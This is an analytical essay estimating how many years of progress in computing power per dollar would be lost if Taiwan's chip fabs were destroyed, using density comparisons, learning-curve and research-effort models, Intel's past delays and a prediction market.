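The Ampere case suggests a smaller loss, but AMD and Nvidia had different designs, and the comparison leaves out power consumption. There is no similar case for Intel, because no outside company has sold the same large chip from both Intel and TSMC. Intel's density is close to Samsung's, so a similar loss is plausible, but nobody has tested it with an AI chip.

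Huawei's three-year gap is closer to an upper bound for other chip designers. TSMC's 3nm process is twice as dense as SMIC's best, but its 2nm process is only 1.3 to 1.4 times as dense as the best processes at Intel and Samsung. Both of those companies can buy the lithography machines that SMIC can't. Part of Huawei's gap also comes from its chip designs, and Nvidia, AMD and Google could keep using their own.

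The bound isn't strict, though. Huawei had years to adapt, and meanwhile it used TSMC dies and a stockpile of foreign memory that nobody could replace after a war. The comparison will also soon be out of date. *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved its next chip up to early 2027, while McGuire expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from about fivefold to seventeenfold by late 2027. If a war over Taiwan also stopped South Korea's fabs, Western designers would lose Samsung's process and most of their high-bandwidth memory, and could for a time be worse off than Huawei is now.

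## Whether progress resumes at its old rate

Moving to a less advanced process would set computing power per dollar back by perhaps six to eighteen months. Whether that setback then grew or shrank would depend on how fast the remaining foundries improved. Growth in computing power per dollar would probably slow for several years and then return to about its old rate, because most of the foundries' constraints would be temporary. Even if process improvement stopped, computing power per dollar would keep growing at half to three quarters of its old rate, because design, memory and packaging would still improve.

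### Reasons to expect the same, slower or faster growth

Much of the work behind each new process happens outside Taiwan, which is the main reason to think growth would continue as before. ASML sells its EUV machines to all the leading foundries, and Intel already uses the newest ones. Tom's Hardware reports that universities and companies in other countries are investing in future designs that stack transistors vertically, and that a director at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute wants the island to cooperate more with those countries.

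The toolmakers would lose a very large customer, but anyone building replacement fabs would have to buy the same machines. Chip designers would also keep competing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel have been narrowing Nvidia's performance lead in data-centre GPUs, though not by enough to threaten its dominance.

However, TSMC's research and production experience would be gone. Its share of the world's process research is hard to estimate because total research budgets don't show how much each company spends on new processes. Intel's $13.8 billion budget in 2025 also paid for chip design, and Samsung's covers memory and phones.

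Fewer companies would also be left to make up for one another's failures. If, hypothetically, each of three foundries had a one-in-four chance of failing to deliver a good new process on time, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in 64 generations. With two foundries, both would fail together once in 16. Samsung and Intel would feel less competitive pressure too, although they would still compete with each other for enormous orders.

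The remaining foundries might instead improve faster than before, at least until they had copied everything up to TSMC's last process. Samsung and Intel would gain TSMC's customers and perhaps some of its engineers, and governments would probably help fund them.

Governments could also push companies to share what they know. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) describes a Japanese precedent. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the government-owned telephone company NTT gave other Japanese firms its designs and production methods for two generations of memory chips. According to a 1989 account that Irwin and Klenow quote, those firms could not otherwise have caught up with their American rivals so quickly. But Samsung and Intel are rivals from different countries, and they would resist handing over their best methods more than NTT did.

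### Whether a bad year has lasting effects

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. They then tested forecasts on the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Their preferred model is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so a bad year raises all later costs by the same factor. The more traditional method fits a straight line to the whole history:

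y_t = y_0 + μ·t + e_t

In this second model, a bad year moves the cost off its trend line, but the cost soon returns to where it would have been.

The random walk predicts that losing Taiwan's fabs would leave computing power per dollar permanently below its old path but growing at the old rate, while the straight line predicts a full recovery. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods. This is some evidence against the industry returning to its old path by itself, but most of the histories they used were too short to test directly whether shocks last.

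The random walk is little help in judging whether the growth rate would survive, because it assumes a constant μ. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that cost trends sometimes break, and their data include several clear cases. They didn't model those breaks, though their forecasts worked reasonably well in spite of them. Losing the leading producer in a war is much more likely to break a trend than an ordinary bad year is.

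The model shows how long a change would take to notice. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year on average, with yearly noise of 0.24 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 1.27. The step down to Samsung's or Intel's process is a factor of roughly 1.3, about the size of one ordinary year's noise.

A change in the growth rate would also be hard to detect. If process improvement had supplied a third of all growth and then stopped, the growth rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.27 a year. If prices were as noisy as transistor costs, it would take about 13 years of price data for this difference to be twice its standard error.

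AI chip prices may be less noisy than transistor costs were, but recent growth has been very uneven. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of purchased AI chips rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. Growth measured over only one of those years could look like a slump or a boom.

### How lost production would slow learning

Wright's law, named after the author of a 1936 study of aircraft, says that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. In logarithms:

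y = y_0 + ω·x

Here x is the logarithm of total production to date and ω is the strength of the effect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated ω for 51 products. For transistors ω was −0.849, so the cost fell by 44% each time total production doubled.

Total transistor production grew by 0.582 a year in natural logarithms, or 79%. Multiplying that by −0.849 gives a yearly change in log cost of −0.49, almost exactly the observed change. This agreement doesn't show that production caused the fall in cost, because Wright's law and a simple yearly trend give the same forecast when production grows steadily. Lafond and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

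The two would differ if production suddenly collapsed. Suppose leading-edge output falls to a fraction s of its former level and then grows at its old rate, r. After t years, total production to date is lower than it would have been by a factor of

s + (1 − s)·e^(−r·t)

and process technology has fallen further behind by this many years:

extra lag = −ln(s + (1 − s)·e^(−r·t)) / r

If Taiwan makes 90% of leading-edge chips, losing its fabs leaves 10% of output (s = 0.1). At the historical growth rate for transistors, the extra lag is 0.9 years after one year and 3.3 years after five, and it never exceeds 4.0 years. In this model, progress slows sharply at first, then recovers its old rate as new production far exceeds what was lost, but it stays behind where it would have been. The rate of progress would be permanently lower only if output also grew more slowly for good.

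The size of the lag depends heavily on how output recovers. If new fabs brought output back to its old path after five years, the extra lag would be only about one month by the tenth year. If output instead grew by 35% a year both before and after the loss, the lag could eventually reach 7.7 years. The 79% figure comes from older data on all kinds of transistors, so it may not fit today's leading-edge chips.

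These calculations also assume that all progress comes from production experience, which almost certainly overstates its effect. Cheaper products sell better, so some of the relationship exists because lower costs increase production. During the Second World War, governments ordered military goods for reasons that had little to do with price, which makes it easier to separate the two effects. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that production experience and technological progress from other sources contributed about equally to falling wartime costs.

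The split appears to be similar for memory chips. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data on seven generations of chips sold between 1974 and 1992 to estimate that doubling production of one generation lowered its cost by 20%, which corresponds to an ω of −0.32. Lafond and colleagues found an ω of −0.68 for memory chips as a whole. Learning to make each generation would then explain a little under half of the overall fall in cost. This comparison is rough because the two studies define production differently, but halving the lag from Wright's law seems reasonable.

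### Learning from a rival that no longer exists

Foundries learn from each other as well as from their own production. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one more, and that it learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones.

Suppose, for simplicity, that TSMC makes 90 of every 100 leading-edge wafers and a single rival makes the other 10. If the rival learns a third as much from each TSMC wafer as from one of its own, it learns as much each year as it would from making 40 wafers itself. If TSMC disappeared, the rival would have to quadruple its output to keep learning at the same pace. It couldn't do that until new fabs opened, so its progress would probably slow for three to five years. But if it eventually made all 100 wafers itself, it would learn two and a half times as fast as before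 and catch up.

How much the early delay would matter depends on whether experience with one process helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience carried over in only two of the seven memory generations, and only weakly. If the same is true of logic chips, all foundries start nearly afresh with each new process, and losing TSMC's long experience would matter less than it appears. But *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROMs, another kind of memory chip.

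More recent research on foundries is more directly relevant and finds a larger role for experience. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) used confidential industry data from 2004 to 2019 to estimate a learning rate of about 22%. It also found that a foundry's experience with one technology helped it with others. Samsung and Intel would therefore start each new process at a disadvantage to where TSMC would have started, though both have decades of experience of their own.

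Goldberg and colleagues also found that learning spreads across borders. They couldn't identify how, but they suspect that chip designers and suppliers carry knowledge between the foundries they work with. This would help Samsung and Intel, because Nvidia, Apple and AMD know a great deal about what TSMC's processes can do and how to fix a design with poor yields, although firms choose what to share. The researchers found no country other than the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

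More orders wouldn't raise yields by themselves, either. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes yield gains to engineers' deliberate work, not to higher volume alone. Some of what engineers learn is specific to the place where they developed the process and is lost when the process moves. A foundry with plenty of wafers but too few experienced engineers might therefore learn more slowly than the calculations above suggest.

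### How lost research would slow progress

Developing better processes also takes more research than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort has had to grow by about 7% a year to keep progress steady.

A simple model of this makes the growth of density A depend on research effort S:

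(dA/dt) / A = θ·S·A^(−β)

The last factor makes each improvement harder than the one before, at a rate set by β, and θ is a constant. If half of the research effort disappears, progress immediately slows by half. But density then rises more slowly, so at any later date the next improvement is easier than it would otherwise have been. If research effort grows by 7% a year again, progress gradually returns to its old rate.

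The extra lag follows the same formula as lost production, with s = 0.5 and r = 0.07. Recovery is much slower because research effort takes about ten years to double, while total transistor production took just over one year.

| Cause of the extra process lag | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output falls by 90%, and experience explains all progress | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
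| Output falls by 90%, and experience explains half of progress | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Research effort falls by 50% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 9.9 |

The table shows how many years of further lag in process technology to add to the two to three years by which Samsung and Intel are already behind. If process improvement supplies a third of the growth in computing per dollar, the extra lag after ten years sets computing per dollar back another 0.7 to 1.4 years. The rows cover some of the same damage, so adding them would count it twice.

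Losing half of all process research is a pessimistic assumption. Toolmakers and materials companies do part of that research, and most of them would survive. Foundries also solve the same problems separately, so losing one would remove less knowledge than its share of spending suggests. Emergency funding could replace some of the rest, but finding experienced process engineers would be harder than raising the money.

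AI could also shorten the recovery. It would probably do more to shorten the pause while designers move their chips to other fabs than to speed up the development of new manufacturing processes. Adapting a chip to Samsung's design rules is mostly work on computers, where AI agents can try many layouts quickly. To test a change in a manufacturing process, engineers have to run real wafers through hundreds of steps, which takes weeks or months. AI could help them choose better experiments and find the causes of defects sooner, but they would still have to wait for the wafers.

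### What happened when Intel fell behind

The leading chip manufacturer has stalled before. In the early 2010s it was Intel, which started shipping 14nm-class chips in mid-2013, while TSMC had only just begun shipping its 16nm class in 2016, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel then planned its 10nm process for 2016 but didn't reach volume production until 2019. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, Intel still had no process below 10nm in 2022, two years after TSMC had started making 5nm chips.

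The growth rate of computing power per dollar did not obviously change in those years. Epoch AI found a steady doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, a period that includes most of Intel's troubles. In its work on GPU performance, Epoch AI also tested whether curves fitted the history of process size, core counts and other features better than a straight line on a log scale, and none fitted noticeably better.

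This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the companies that designed those GPUs mostly used TSMC and Samsung. Intel's delay hurt Intel's own processors, and the GPU trend would have continued even if no one had replaced Intel. Intel's processors would be a fairer test, and the main effect there was that buyers could turn to AMD, whose chips TSMC manufactured.

Growth in computing per dollar did slow earlier. AI Impacts found that computing per dollar had grown tenfold every four years over a quarter of a century, but that by the 2010s the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to improve as much, so annual growth had fallen from 78% to between 15% and 26%. Growth showed no sign of slowing further between 2011 and 2017, while Intel was falling behind. Epoch AI's larger dataset puts the later rate at tenfold every 8.2 years, which implies a smaller but still substantial slowdown.

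Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors dated the slowdown to the mid-2000s, about when smaller transistors stopped bringing proportional reductions in power use. The clearest change in the trend therefore seems to come from a physical limit that affected every manufacturer, at a time when the leading company was doing well.

Intel's stall still doesn't show that losing TSMC would be harmless. When TSMC overtook Intel, it had a large phone-chip business and a full staff, and Intel's fabs kept running. If Taiwan's fabs were lost, the new leader would start two to three years behind TSMC, with too few fabs and every customer arriving at once. Intel's stall also shows that a company with ample money and skilled engineers can lose several years on a single process. If Intel or Samsung had a similar delay, only the other would be left to keep the trend going.

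### If transistors stop shrinking anyway

Growth could slow in the 2030s even if nothing happened to Taiwan, and that would change the number of years lost. Epoch AI tested those curves in a model that assumes transistors can't shrink much below the size of a silicon atom. The model predicts that GPU performance will level off between 2027 and 2035. In it, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030, and designers run out of ways to fit in more cores in about 2033. An industry roadmap that Epoch AI cites projected that the smallest features would stop shrinking around 2028.

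Those dates look early. TSMC and Intel plan new processes for 2028, and Samsung plans one for 2029. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that a 0.9nm-class process will arrive in about 2032. The model also leaves out chips that stack circuits on top of each other.

If transistors do stop shrinking, Samsung and Intel would find it easier to close the gap left by the loss of Taiwan, because even slow progress would bring them level with processes that had stopped improving. A slowdown that would have happened anyway could also be mistaken for an effect of the war. The number of years lost depends on what Taiwan's fabs would have achieved by the same date, which may be less than the old trend suggests.

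### A forecast from five traders

In Manifold's market *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030, what will FLOP/s per dollar*, people bet play money on how the performance per dollar of the top machine-learning GPUs ten years after an invasion will compare with the level just before it. The table converts each answer into years of progress lost as of the tenth year, using the older and the more recent growth rates.

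| Performance per dollar relative to before the invasion | Probability | Years lost if it would have doubled every 2.5 years | Years lost if it would have grown 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 times | 8% | Over 12.5 | Over 11.7 |
| 0.5–1 times | 11% | 10–12.5 | 10–11.7 |
| 1–2 times | 11% | 7.5–10 | 8.3–10 |
| 2–4 times | 24% | 5–7.5 | 6.5–8.3 |
| 4–8 times | 18% | 2.5–5 | 4.8–6.5 |
| Over 8 times | 29% | Under 2.5 | Under 4.8 |

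Median performance per dollar ten years after the invasion is about 3.6 times the level before it. If performance per dollar normally doubled every 2.5 years, it would rise 16-fold in that time, so the median implies 5.4 years of lost progress. If it normally grew 49% a year, it would rise 54-fold, and the median would imply 6.8 years lost. Both losses are several times the technical setback estimated from the chipmaking processes themselves.

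Part of the difference is that the market concerns actual prices, which would reflect any remaining shortage and other damage from the war. The most likely answer, "over 8 times", also covers everything from no setback to one of a few years.

But the odds are very weak evidence. Only five people had traded in the market, for a total of about 135 units of play money. The site gives new users 1,000 units to start with, so one person could have moved the ten-year odds a long way. By comparison, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* had 938 traders and a volume of about 540,000.

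Even a well-informed forecast of performance per dollar ten years out couldn't show whether the loss caused a one-time drop or slower growth. The next table shows three paths that all reach 3.6 times the starting level after ten years, assuming that performance per dollar would otherwise have doubled every 2.5 years.

| Path | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate 4.4-fold drop, then growth at the old rate | 0.9 | 3.6 | 58 |
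| No progress for 5.4 years, then growth at the old rate | 1.0 | 3.6 | 58 |
| No drop, but growth slows to 14% a year | 1.9 | 3.6 | 13 |
| No invasion | 4 | 16 | 256 |

A second forecast for year five would separate the slower growth from the other two paths. If R₅ and R₁₀ are the ratios after five and ten years, and growth is steady after the initial drop, the size of the drop is

d = R₁₀ / R₅²

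A five-year ratio of 0.9 gives a drop of about 4.4, while a ratio of 1.9 gives no drop. Manifold has a companion market on the five-year ratio, but combining the two medians would work only if traders in both markets had the same scenario in mind. The formula also can't distinguish an immediate drop from a long pause, because both lead to almost the same result after five years. Distinguishing them would require a forecast for the first year or two, when the chip shortage would affect prices most.
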